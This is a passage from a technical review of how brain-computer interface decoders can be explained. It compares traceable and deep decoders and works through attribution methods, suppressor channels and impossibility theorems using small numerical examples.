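With α at 0.999 and 200 samples per second, half the weight in this average falls on samples more than about 3.5 seconds old. Another method, Euclidean alignment, rescales each trial using the average covariance of a set of the person's trials. With either method, the same voltages can produce different predictions at different times, and an attribution map of a single trial will not show why.

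### Size, and what a log leaves out

Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026), in *EEG-FM-Audit*, give the number of parameters, the values that training sets, for several decoders:

| Decoder | Type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | Compact convolutional network | 1,600–9,400 |
| TS-SEFFNet | Larger convolutional network | 321,000–337,000 |
| LaBraM, smallest version | Foundation model | 5.8 million |
| NeuroLM, smallest version | Foundation model | 253 million |

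LaBraM also comes in a version with 369 million parameters, and NeuroLM in one with 1.7 billion, according to Liu and colleagues. The largest model in their survey has 7 billion.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a decoder is to trace. For the same two-second trial that EEGNet receives, a linear decoder with one weight per voltage for each of the four movements would have 22,532 parameters, more than twice as many as the largest EEGNet in the table. It would still be easy to trace because each weight's effect is separate from the rest.

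No information is missing either, since software can log and replay every step. EEGNet's first layer slides eight filters of 32 weights along 22 channels of 256 samples each, which takes about 1.4 million multiplications. A person doing one per second without a break would need about 17 days to repeat them, while a laptop can do it almost instantly.

The log lacks a summary that a person can follow. For a linear decoder, an engineer can list the ten largest contributions and add up the rest to state exactly how much the list leaves out. This doesn't work for a deep network, because a step that contributes little by itself may have switched a more important one on or off. So a short account of a deep network's prediction is usually an approximation, and somebody has to test how accurate it is.

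### Overlapping electrodes

Brain recordings bring further difficulties, and some of them affect linear decoders too. A scalp electrode does not record only the piece of brain beneath it, because current from each source spreads through the head and reaches many electrodes. The standard model of this is

x = Wz

where x holds the voltages at the electrodes, z holds the activity of the sources, and W describes how the current spreads. There are usually far more sources than electrodes, so many different patterns of brain activity would produce the same recording, and choosing among them takes extra assumptions. *EEG-PRISM* gives the strong correlations between electrodes as a reason why attributions for single channels can mislead.

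Suppose two neighbouring electrodes record exactly the same rhythm. A decoder would make the same prediction whether it put all its weight on the left one, all on the right one or half on each, but an attribution map would look quite different in the three cases.

Signal preparation can mix the channels further. A standard step is to subtract the average of all electrodes from each one. With 22 electrodes, a blink that adds 110 microvolts at a single frontal electrode lowers every other channel by 5 microvolts. A channel over the motor cortex then carries a trace of the blink, so an attribution to that channel may partly reflect eye activity.

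### Drifting signals

Implanted electrodes move slightly relative to the neurons around them, so a decoder that fits one day's signals may fit the next day's badly. For this reason, Cubillos, Revach and colleagues trained new decoders every day in *Exploring the trade-off between deep-learning and explainable models for brain-machine interfaces* (2024). Some systems need retraining far less often, including the speech decoder in *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*.

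If a maker recalibrates a decoder, its weights change, and earlier evidence that an explanation method, such as attribution mapping, is faithful may no longer apply. The maker would have to test the method again after each recalibration or show that the earlier result holds across many of them. Only the second option seems practical for a speech implant that recalibrates continuously in the background, as in the study by Card and colleagues.

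### When a language model changes the word

Many speech decoders combine the network's output with a language model, as the one used by Card and colleagues does. In a simplified form, the system picks the words with the highest value of

log p(words from the brain signal) + λ log p(words from the language model)

where λ sets how much the language model counts. Suppose a farmer with a speech implant tries to say "Where is the goat?" The network gives "goat" a probability of 0.6 and "coat" 0.4. The language model finds coats more common in such sentences and gives "goat" 0.001 and "coat" 0.02. With λ at 1, the combined values correspond to 0.0006 for "goat" and 0.008 for "coat", so "coat" appears on the screen. The network had the right word.

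This part of the system is much easier to explain than the network, if the maker logs both scores. An engineer could then tell the farmer that the language model had changed the word and by how much, and could lower λ if it kept happening. Cubillos and colleagues suggest that the balance could shift within a sentence, towards brain activity at the start of a word or when sounds come in an unusual order.

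NeuroLM does not allow this separation, because a language model inside the decoder generates the answer, such as "yes" or "no". To find out what pretrained language models contribute to EEG decoding, Wang and colleagues replaced one with three attention layers that started from random weights. They report that the contribution depends heavily on the design of the rest of the model. So a maker can't assume that the language model's knowledge of words helps, or that it is harmless.

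### The case for a simpler decoder

Makers could avoid these problems by using decoders that people can trace. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy they would lose, and estimates of the loss vary a good deal.

The Kalman filter, a method from control engineering, is the usual traceable choice for decoding movement. In *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates*, Willsey, Nason-Tomaszewski and colleagues (2022) report that monkeys controlling virtual fingers achieved 36% more throughput, a measure that combines speed and difficulty, with neural networks than with a Kalman filter. The best network still led by 14% after the researchers had tuned the filter and allowed ten months of extra practice with it. However, a similar network did worse than a plain Kalman filter in live control when Cubillos and colleagues tested it without the recalibration step that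 the earlier team had used for its best results.

### KalmanNet

A study by Cubillos and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, predates many current decoders but remains useful because it tested traceable and deep decoders on the same task. Two monkeys with electrodes in the motor cortex moved their index finger, and separately their other three fingers as a group, to targets on a screen. Every 50 milliseconds, each decoder received the signal strength on each channel and estimated how the fingers were moving. The researchers compared a Kalman filter, a feedforward network, a recurrent network called an LSTM and a hybrid called KalmanNet. They tested all four on recorded data from 13 days, and one monkey also used them live over five days.

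A Kalman filter combines a prediction based on the previous moment with new evidence from the brain. It tracks a state x, here the positions and velocities of the two finger groups, in two steps:

- Predict: x′ₜ = A xₜ₋₁
- Update: xₜ = (I − KC) x′ₜ + K yₜ

The matrix A describes how the fingers tend to move, yₜ is the brain recording, C converts a given state into the expected recording, and I is the identity matrix. K, the Kalman gain, sets the balance between prediction and recording. In a version with a single number for speed and C equal to 1, if the filter predicts a speed of 0.2, the brain signal indicates 0.6 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, with half coming from the prediction and half from the brain signal.

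An ordinary Kalman filter calculates the gain from fixed estimates of noise:

- P′ₜ = A Pₜ₋₁ Aᵀ + W
- Kₜ = P′ₜ Cᵀ (C P′ₜ Cᵀ + Q)⁻¹

P is the uncertainty about the state, W is the noise in the movement model, and Q is the noise in the recording. The recording y does not appear in either formula, and in the experiment K settled at a constant value within a few seconds. Once it has settled, the filter is a linear decoder with a memory:

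xₜ = K yₜ + MK yₜ₋₁ + M²K yₜ₋₂ + …, where M = (I − KC)A

An engineer can therefore calculate what each channel contributed at each past moment. Memory makes tracing take longer, but it becomes an obstacle only when the decoder is also nonlinear.

KalmanNet keeps A, C and the predict and update steps, but uses a neural network to calculate K. The network has three recurrent modules and seven other layers. Every 50 milliseconds, it calculates a new K from the latest change in the recording, the difference between the actual and expected recordings, the latest change in the estimated state and the size of the last correction.

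KalmanNet is thus only partly traceable. For any estimate, an engineer can separate the movement model's contribution from the brain's, and can divide the brain's contribution among the channels because K yₜ is a sum. But this breakdown takes K as given, and explaining K means explaining a deep network. Each channel also affects K, and the sum leaves that influence out.

The researchers did find that K rose and fell with the estimated speed, with a correlation of 0.79 on recorded data and 0.60 in live use. KalmanNet relied mainly on the brain signal during fast movement, and used the movement model, in which speed dies away by itself, to stop. This is an unusually clear global explanation.

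To test the explanation, researchers modified an ordinary Kalman filter so that its noise setting W increased with true finger speed. Its velocity estimates became about as accurate as KalmanNet's, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.65. The test seems weaker than this match suggests, because the modified filter needed the true speed, which no decoder knows in live use, and a decoder given part of the answer may improve for that reason alone. The modified filter's gain also followed speed much less closely than KalmanNet's did, with a correlation of only 0.21.

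On recorded data, KalmanNet estimated velocity better than the ordinary Kalman filter and did not differ significantly from the LSTM. In live use, the monkey completed 97% of trials with KalmanNet and 90% with the LSTM, and its movements were smoother but slower with KalmanNet. The live comparison with the LSTM covered only one day and one animal, so it can't establish which decoder is better.

Noise increased KalmanNet's error far more than that of the ordinary Kalman filter or the LSTM. The researchers added artificial bursts to the recordings, like those a loose connector might cause. When the bursts were 100 times the normal variation and lasted 150 milliseconds, KalmanNet's squared error rose by a factor of about 4,300, although the paper's discussion puts the maximum at 1,000. The ordinary Kalman filter's error rose about 100-fold and the LSTM's only about twofold. In a Kalman update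 with a fixed gain, a huge input produces a huge change in the output. An LSTM passes its inputs through functions with a fixed maximum, which probably protected it. A traceable decoder may therefore not be the safer choice for a robotic arm.

The Kalman filter generalized better when the researchers bent the monkey's wrist and added a spring that resisted the fingers. Training on the normal task instead of under the new conditions increased error by 8% for the Kalman filter, 34% for the feedforward network, 44% for KalmanNet and 50% for the LSTM. The Kalman filter was still the least accurate of the four.

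### A traceable decoder that competes with networks

Perkins and colleagues later took a different approach with a decoder called MINT. During training, it stores typical sequences of neural activity and the movement that accompanied each moment. To decode, it calculates how probable the last few hundred milliseconds of spikes would be at each stored moment, then interpolates between the two best matches from different sequences.

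The comparison between stored moments is a sum over neurons and short time bins, so people can read it like a linear decoder. MINT assumes that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random events that occur at a given rate. Under that assumption, one neuron in one bin provides this much evidence for stored moment A over stored moment B:

s ln(a/b) − (a − b)

Here s is the number of spikes, and a and b are the numbers expected at A and B. If two spikes are expected at A and one at B, and the neuron fires three, its term is 3 × 0.69 − 1, or about 1.1 in favour of A. If the neuron stays silent, its term is 1 in favour of B. With 200 neurons and ten bins there are 2,000 terms, and they add up exactly to the overall preference for A or B. An engineer could report that the recording resembled the moment 240 milliseconds into a reach to the right, and name the neurons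 that provided most of the evidence.

MINT beat the Kalman filter and the other traceable methods in every comparison, and it beat neural networks and similarly flexible methods in 37 of 42. It also stayed accurate when most neurons were missing. On the artificial network with 1,200 neurons, a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in muscle activity using every neuron, but only 77% using 5% of them. MINT explained about 97% in both cases. The 5% test is more realistic because real implants record a tiny fraction of the neurons involved in a movement.

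This evidence has limits. Perkins and colleagues compared the decoders on recordings from monkeys, without live control. Neural networks did better than MINT on a data set in which the animals never repeated a movement, and the researchers needed a neural network, AutoLFADS, to build MINT's library for that data set. When they trained decoders on forward pedalling and tested them on backward pedalling, every method failed, including MINT.

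MINT at least warns the user in such situations. If even the best match makes the observed spikes improbable, the device can report that the recording is unlike anything in its library. A softmax score gives no such warning because it only compares the available answers with each other. Some EEG decoders also justify their output with similar stored examples, and clinicians have tested a few of these decoders.

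### What simplicity costs in EEG

MINT needs spikes from individual neurons, which scalp electrodes can't record, so for EEG the nearest thing to a traceable decoder is a pipeline of hand-designed features and a simple classifier. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, on some tasks from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. "New person" means the decoder had no labelled data from the person it was tested on, and "little data" means it learned from a small sample of that person's recordings.

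| Task | Hand-designed pipeline | Best deep network trained from scratch | Best foundation model, fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four imagined movements, new person | 38.2 | 46.8 | 53.0 |
| Four imagined movements, little data | 60.6 | 58.7 | 50.3 |
| P300 response, new person | 65.1 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| P300 response, little data | 54.5 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
| Seizures, new person | 69.1 | 80.2 | 78.1 |
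| Seizures, little data | 77.7 | 91.6 | 88.5 |
| Abnormal recordings, new person | 66.0 | 81.5 | 81.9 |

The comparison slightly favors the deep networks, because each of their figures is the best of several models, while the hand-designed column has only one candidate per task. Even so, most of the gaps are too large for that to explain. The traceable option scores 11 to 14 percentage points lower for seizures, which would mean more missed seizures or false alarms for patients, and about 16 points lower for abnormal recordings. The exception is imagined movement with a short personal calibration, where the simple pipeline is the most accurate, so a maker of that kind of interface would need a good reason to choose a foundation model.

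The hand-designed pipelines are not perfectly traceable either. Most end in a linear classifier, so people can see how much each feature contributed, but a feature such as the power of a rhythm is a nonlinear function of the voltages. Using such features may be an advantage for a neurologist, who already thinks in terms of rhythms. The seizure pipeline uses a support vector machine, and people can read each feature's contribution from it directly only if it is linear.

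For most of these tasks, the largest models seem to add little accuracy. Wang and colleagues tuned small networks as carefully as large ones and found that the small ones sometimes matched or beat foundation models. They also found that the foundation models needed pretraining when labelled data were scarce, but that result compares a large model with and without pretraining, so it does not show that a maker needs a large model. A seizure detector could therefore often use a compact network with little or no loss of accuracy. That network would be easier to study, but its maker would still need a post-hoc method to explain a single prediction.

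## How attribution methods work and what theory says about them

Attribution, the most common post-hoc way to explain a single prediction, gives each input a number for its contribution. There are many attribution methods, and their results often differ because each measures something slightly different about the network. Theory can show what the numbers mean and which conclusions they don't support, but not how often they mislead people on real recordings.

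In the formulas below, F(x) is the decoder's raw score for the class it predicted, xᵢ is one input (usually the voltage at one channel and moment), and Cᵢ is that input's contribution. Some methods measure contributions relative to a reference recording x′, called the baseline.

Before using an attribution method, someone has to choose which output to explain. Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, applied five methods to a network that scores each 30-second stretch of sleep. A later step compares scores across neighbouring stretches and picks the final stages, but the researchers explained only the network's scores. If that step changes a stretch from "REM" to "wake", the attribution map explains the network's "REM" score rather than the stage reported to the sleep clinic.

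### Methods that follow the gradient

A saliency map is the plain gradient:

Cᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if one voltage rose slightly and the rest of the trial stayed the same. Software obtains the gradient for every input at once by running the network forwards and then working backwards through its layers, so a saliency map takes little computation. But the gradient only measures sensitivity to small changes, so it can be zero for an input that matters. For example, the unit from the previous section, y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), outputs zero when both inputs are 0.4. A small change to either input leaves the output at zero, although doubling both would switch the unit on. Many saliency maps also drop the sign of the gradient, so a reader can't tell whether a higher voltage would raise or lower the score.

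Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a rate into an amount:

Cᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

For a linear decoder, gradient times input gives the exact contribution wᵢxᵢ described in the previous section. If the decoder is nonlinear, the contributions can be wrong. For example, one nonlinear unit outputs 3 for inputs of 3 and 1, but gradient times input gives contributions of 3 and 1, which add up to 4.

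Integrated gradients corrects the total by looking at more than one point. The method blends the baseline gradually into the trial, computes the gradient at each blend, averages the gradients and multiplies by the difference between trial and baseline:

Cᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the trial. With a baseline of zero, the unit stays off for the first quarter of the way to (3, 1) and has a gradient of 1 after that. The average gradient is therefore 0.75, and the contributions are 2.25 and 0.75. They add up to 3, and in general

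Σ Cᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Researchers call this property completeness. It holds because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise. Software uses a limited number of blends (Sandhu and colleagues used 50), which leaves a small, measurable error. A more serious weakness is that the blends may not resemble real recordings. For example, in the blend halfway to a flat line, every wave has half its original height, and the decoder may never have been trained on such a signal.

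DeepLIFT is a cheaper way to get contributions that add up. It runs the decoder once on the baseline and once on the trial. On the way back through the network, it replaces the gradient of each nonlinear function f with the average slope between the two runs:

slope = (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

where z and z′ are what the function receives in the trial and the baseline. For the unit, z goes from −1 to 3 and the output from 0 to 3, so the slope is 0.75 and the contributions match those of integrated gradients. In a deeper network the two methods can differ.

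Methods with the same name can use different calculations. Sandhu and colleagues describe their DeepLIFT software as multiplying the difference from the baseline by the average of just two gradients, one at the baseline and one at the trial. On the unit, that formula gives 1.5 and 0.5, which leaves a third of the output unexplained.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among its own inputs in proportion to what they added to its weighted sum:

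Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ, with the sum running over the units j that input i feeds

Rⱼ is the share that reached unit j, and zⱼ is that unit's weighted sum, including its constant. The constants also receive a share, so the inputs' shares alone may not add up to the score. The rule has several versions, including one that adds a small number to zⱼ to avoid dividing by a value near zero, and transformers need their own rules. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* that LRP gives the same result as gradient times input on one of the two EEG networks they studied, because that network's only nonlinear functions are rectified linear units.

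Grad-CAM doesn't go all the way back to the input. It stops at a late convolutional layer, where Aₖ(t) is the output of filter k at position t:

M(t) = max(0, Σₖ gₖAₖ(t)), where gₖ is the average of ∂F/∂Aₖ(t) over all positions

The software then stretches the map M to the length of the trial. In the sleep study by Sandhu and colleagues, it stretched 718 values across 3,000 samples. EEGNet's spatial filters merge the electrodes before the signal reaches the late layers, so a Grad-CAM map taken there can show when something mattered but not at which electrode.

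A matrix of several thousand contributions is too much to read, whichever method produced it, so Cui and colleagues average the contributions over time to get one number per electrode, which they can draw as a scalp map. An electrode that contributes +4 at one moment and −4 at another will then appear to have contributed nothing.

### Methods that change the input

Occlusion needs no access to the network's layers. It replaces one part of the recording, often with zeros, and measures the difference:

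Cᵢ = F(x) − F(x with part i replaced)

This requires one run of the decoder per part. The method works poorly when parts depend on each other. If two electrodes carry the same rhythm and the decoder needs only one of them, hiding either one alone doesn't change the output, so both look irrelevant. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, point out that the researcher would have to know about these dependencies beforehand to hide the right parts together.

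Shapley values, from game theory, deal with this by trying every combination. Let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in the set S keep their values from the trial and a background data set supplies the rest. With n inputs, the contribution of input i is

Cᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with the sum running over all sets S that leave out i

The formula gives the change in the score when input i is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time. For the unit with inputs 3 and 1 and a background of zeros, adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding x₂ then raises it to 3. In the other order, adding x₂ leaves the output at 0, and adding x₁ then raises it to 3. The averages are 2.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

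Calculating Shapley values exactly for 22 electrodes requires evaluating about 4.2 million sets of electrodes, and doing so for the 5,632 separate voltages of an EEGNet trial is infeasible. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate these values. The version in Sandhu and colleagues' study averages gradients over 20 background stretches of recording from the same sleeper.

LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the trial, runs the decoder on all of them and fits a linear model to the results, in which copies closer to the original count more. The linear model's weights are the explanation. They depend on how much the copies differ from the trial, and a second run with new random copies can give different weights.

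The table shows what each method makes of the unit with inputs 3 and 1, output 3 and, where needed, a baseline of zero.

| Method | Contributions of x₁ and x₂ | Do they add up to the change in output? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 1 | No | One pass forwards, one back |
| Gradient times input | 3 and 1 | Not in general | One pass forwards, one back |
| Integrated gradients | 2.25 and 0.75 | Yes, apart from a small numerical error | Typically 50–100 passes each way |
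| DeepLIFT | 2.25 and 0.75 | Yes | Two passes forwards, one back |
| LRP | 3 and 1, with −1 for the constant | Only if the constants count | One pass forwards, one back |
| Grad-CAM | None, as the unit has no convolutional layer | No | One pass forwards, part of one back |
| Occlusion | 3 and 1 | No | One run per part |
| Shapley values | 2.5 and 0.5 | Yes | Up to 2ⁿ sets of inputs |
| LIME | About 1 and 1 for small alterations | No | Often hundreds or thousands of runs |

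Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give attributions that sum to the full output of 3, but they divide it differently among the inputs. Completeness is a useful check on the total, but it doesn't show whether a division is correct.

Transformers already compute an attention weight for every pair of tokens, which sets how much of a token's content goes into the mix. The token's effect also depends on what that content is, so attention weights are not attributions. For example, if a layer gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens whose values are 0.1 and 5, they add 0.09 and 0.5 to the result, and the token with the smaller weight contributes more. Attention weights also can't be negative, so they can't mark evidence against a class.

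### Two channels and one signal

The disagreements so far came from a nonlinear function. A linear decoder with two channels has a different problem, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained for brain recordings. Channel 1 records the signal of interest s plus noise d, and channel 2 records only the noise:

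x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Channel 1 might sit over the motor cortex and channel 2 near the eyes, with blinks as the noise. The best decoder, F(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s, subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 and recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, then x₁ is 4, x₂ is 3, and the output is 1.

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives channel 1 a contribution of +4 and channel 2 a contribution of −3. DeepLIFT, LRP, gradient times input and Shapley values all give the same result because the decoder is linear, so their agreement doesn't show that the result is useful. Channel 2, the eye electrode, holds no information about the intention to move, but a clinician who saw the −3 might conclude that it held strong evidence against that intention.

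If the baseline is instead (3, 3), a recording with the same noise and no signal, channel 1 gets (4 − 3) × 1 = +1 and channel 2 gets (3 − 3) × (−1) = 0. These contributions look much more sensible, but the decoder outputs 0 for both baselines, so both sets of contributions add up to 1 and we can't use completeness to choose between them.

Nobody can construct the better baseline for a real trial without knowing the noise. Researchers usually choose zeros, as Cui and colleagues did. The meaning of zero depends on how the researchers prepared the data. Sandhu and colleagues defend a flat signal as representing the absence of neural activity, but note that after their normalisation it corresponds to the sleeper's average voltage.

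Shapley values similarly require choosing how to fill in missing inputs. The common version of SHAP draws them from background data, ignoring the inputs that remain, which gives +4 and −3 again if both channels average zero. Another version draws values consistent with the remaining inputs. Suppose the signal and the noise follow independent bell curves around zero, with variances of 1 and 9. Given only channel 1's reading of 4, the expected signal is 0.4, because the signal accounts for a tenth of that channel's variance. Given only channel 2's reading, the expected signal is 0. Averaging over the two orders of adding the channels gives channel 1 a contribution of (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and channel 2 (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3.

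The contribution of the noise channel can therefore be −3, 0 or +0.3. Each figure comes from a recognised method that accounts for the output exactly, so including one of them in a compliance file without the baseline or the filling-in rule gives a regulator very little information.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a range of methods on a slightly more general version of this problem. Plain gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP all give the noise channel a nonzero value. For a linear decoder, integrated gradients reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is zero for channel 2 whenever the baseline contains the same noise as the trial. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that integrated gradients gives the noise channel a nonzero value for any baseline other than the trial itself.

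### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to separate the decoder's filter from its activation pattern, since people tend to read both off the same weights. The weights form the filter, which describes how to combine the channels to extract the signal. The activation pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, so nobody can tell from a single weight which of the two it is doing.

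For a linear decoder with one output, a short formula converts the filter w into the pattern a:

a = Σₓw / Var(F)

Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels, and Var(F) is the variance of the output. With variances of 1 for the signal and 9 for the noise, channel 1 has a variance of 10, channel 2 has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 9. The filter is (1, −1), so the calculation is

- channel 1: (10 × 1 + 9 × (−1)) / 1 = 1
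- channel 2: (9 × 1 + 9 × (−1)) / 1 = 0

The pattern (1, 0) correctly shows that the signal appears only in channel 1. The filter and the pattern have the same shape only if the channels are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is rarely true of brain recordings.

In another of their examples, the best linear decoder gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the uninformative channel 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92. Weights can also mislead about timing. A decoder that subtracts the activity before a stimulus from the activity after it needs large weights on both periods, so a reader of those weights might think that the brain responded before the stimulus.

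Activation patterns are better than filters for showing a surgeon where a function is located. They are less useful to someone disputing a prediction, because the pattern is the same for every trial. The formula also applies only to linear decoders, although *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes later methods that extend the idea to nonlinear models and single predictions.

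Statisticians call an input like channel 2 a suppressor because it improves a prediction without carrying any information about the answer. Setting channel 2 to zero changes the output from 1 to 4 and, over many trials, lowers the decoder's accuracy, so a deletion test would confirm that channel 2 is important. Širca and colleagues found that movement decoders lose accuracy without the electrodes that should carry no movement signal. Those decoders may be exploiting eye movements, or they may be properly subtracting them from the other electrodes' signals.

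Counterfactual explanations, which the EU Court of Justice suggested, have the same difficulty. For the two-channel decoder, the smallest change that brings the output from 1 to 0 moves the readings from (4, 3) to (3.5, 3.5). Half of that change is in a channel that has nothing to do with the person's intention.

One way out is to attribute the prediction to sources inside the head instead of electrodes. *EEG-PRISM* gives a formula for this, which works with LRP, DeepLIFT and the gradient methods if the baseline is zero. With x = Wz linking sources z to electrodes x, the contribution of source i is

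Cᵢ(source) = zᵢ Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ Cⱼ / xⱼ, with the sum running over the electrodes j

In the two-channel example, the sources are the signal and the noise. The signal reaches only channel 1, so its contribution is 1 × (4/4) = 1. The noise reaches both channels, so its contribution is 3 × (4/4 − 3/3) = 0. These values replace the misleading +4 and −3, and the baseline is unchanged.

This calculation used the true sources, but for a real scalp recording, software has to estimate them, and an error in the estimate carries over into the attribution. Still, the calculation suggests that some of the problems with scalp maps come from the choice of what to attribute the prediction to, and that a more elaborate attribution method won't fix those problems.

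### The impossibility theorem

The two-channel decoder is simple enough that anyone can see what an attribution leaves out. With a deep network, users have to infer its behaviour from the attribution, and Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) showed in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this inference can fail completely. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A complete method gives contributions that add up to the difference between the trial's score and the average score over the baseline. A linear method, in their sense, explains each part separately when the score is a sum of separate functions of the inputs.

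Two imaginary drowsiness detectors show the idea behind the proof. Each uses only the strength of a slow rhythm. The baseline is a normal rhythm, at strength 1, and the driver's rhythm is at strength 2. Both detectors give a score of 0 at the baseline and 1 for the driver, but they behave differently in between:

- Detector A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Detector B's score rises to 3 at strength 1.5, then falls back to 1 at strength 2.

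A complete method has to give the rhythm a contribution of +1 in both detectors. But a slightly weaker rhythm would lower the driver's score in A and raise it in B. Someone who sees only the +1 can't tell which detector it came from.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this to yes-or-no questions about the decoder's behaviour near a trial, such as whether the score would rise if an input rose slightly. Any rule for answering such a question from the attributions alone has two accuracy rates, one for when the true answer is yes and one for when it is no, each measured on the decoder for which that rate is lowest. The two rates can't add up to more than 1, which is the total that tossing a coin gets.

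The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the class of possible decoders must include ones that bend as detector B does, a condition neural networks easily meet. Second, the baseline must include recordings outside the neighbourhood being asked about, as a flat line or a set of other trials normally does. The result then applies to questions about how a model behaves locally, whether it relies on a spurious input, and what someone could change to get a different outcome. A regulator or a driver might well ask any of these questions.

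*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) wrongly describes the result as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, since integrated gradients satisfies both. The paper's own theorem, which was checked by computer, shows that if inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can match the model, stay the same after retraining and still rank every pair. The theorem concerns global rankings, so it doesn't settle anything about a single prediction. It is still a reason to be cautious about ranking neighbouring electrodes, because their order may reverse the next time the maker retrains the decoder.

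The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers the worst case and does not estimate how often trained decoders behave like detector B. Training on noisy recordings may favour smoother functions, in which case attributions would do better than the theorem guarantees, but only experiments can show whether it does. The theorem also does not cover methods that lack one of the properties it assumes, such as the plain gradient. The gradient is +1 for detector A and −4 for detector B, so it tells them apart, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can answer questions about a small enough neighbourhood of the input.

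*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it tells the user something beyond the prediction itself, by ruling out some combination of predictions for other inputs that the user would otherwise have had to consider possible. Whether an explanation does this depends on how restricted the set of possible decoders is. If the decoder could be any differentiable function, a gradient is not informative, because the function could have that slope at the trial and do anything a short distance away. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Explaining more trials doesn't help, as long as their number is finite.

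Their positive results may be more useful to a maker. The same explanations become informative once the user knows that the function is simple enough. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of input, then for a step of size h

|F(x + h) − F(x) − gh| ≤ Lh²/2

where g is the gradient at the trial. Suppose g is 2 and L is 4. A step of 0.1 will raise the score by 0.2, give or take 0.02. A step of 1 will raise it by 2, give or take 2, so it might not rise at all. A saliency map that came with such a bound would support real conclusions, although tight bounds are hard to calculate for large networks. Günther and colleagues prove their theorems for tabular data, but a trial is also a list of numbers, and the argument about gradients should carry over.

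### Asking a narrower question

A defender of attribution methods could accept all these proofs and reply that they show only what happens when people use a method to answer the wrong question. Each method would still be valid for a narrower question, provided that someone states it. For example, the −3 for channel 2 is a correct answer to "How would the output differ if this channel read zero?" A technician worried about a loose electrode would find it more useful than the 0 in the activation pattern.

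The reply has some support among the critics. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that researchers should define the problem before designing a method for it. In their example, a regulator wants to know whether a protected attribute such as sex unduly affects decisions, a physician worries about confounds, and a developer wants to remove unused inputs. They argue that no single explanation can serve all three. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the task concretely, and add that running the model repeatedly can then work better than many complex attribution methods.

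It is also easy to find cases where a method looks broken only because the reader had another question in mind. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models in which the only relevant input has a SHAP score of 0. A small model of this kind has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
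| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When both inputs are 1, input 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever input 2 is. But the Shapley value of input 1 is 0, and that of input 2 is −0.5. Adding input 1 first lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1, and adding it second raises it from 0.5 to 1, so the two effects cancel. The Shapley value correctly averages an input's effects over the orders in which inputs can be added, but it can't be relied on to identify the input that guarantees the result.

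The reply is more convincing for some methods than for others. Gradients and occlusion can be used to answer questions that make sense without the method, and anyone with access to the decoder can check the answers by changing the input and running it again. For integrated gradients, the matching question is how to divide the difference in the decoder's output between two recordings among the inputs, using the average slope along a straight line between the recordings. That question nearly describes the algorithm, and probably no patient or regulator would want to know the answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues similarly criticize LIME because its inventors never said which inputs it should highlight, so its output became the definition of importance.

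The suspended train driver can ask whether the headband would still have flagged drowsiness if the slow rhythm had been weaker. To find out, the maker could weaken the rhythm in the recording by 10%, then 20%, and so on, running the decoder each time until the flag disappeared. This would give the driver an answer in the form that the Court of Justice suggested, and neither the question nor the answer depends on an attribution method. The maker would still have to explain how it weakened the rhythm and show that the edited recording looked like ordinary EEG, because a decoder may respond to an unnatural signal in ways unrelated to how it responds to a driver.

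## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

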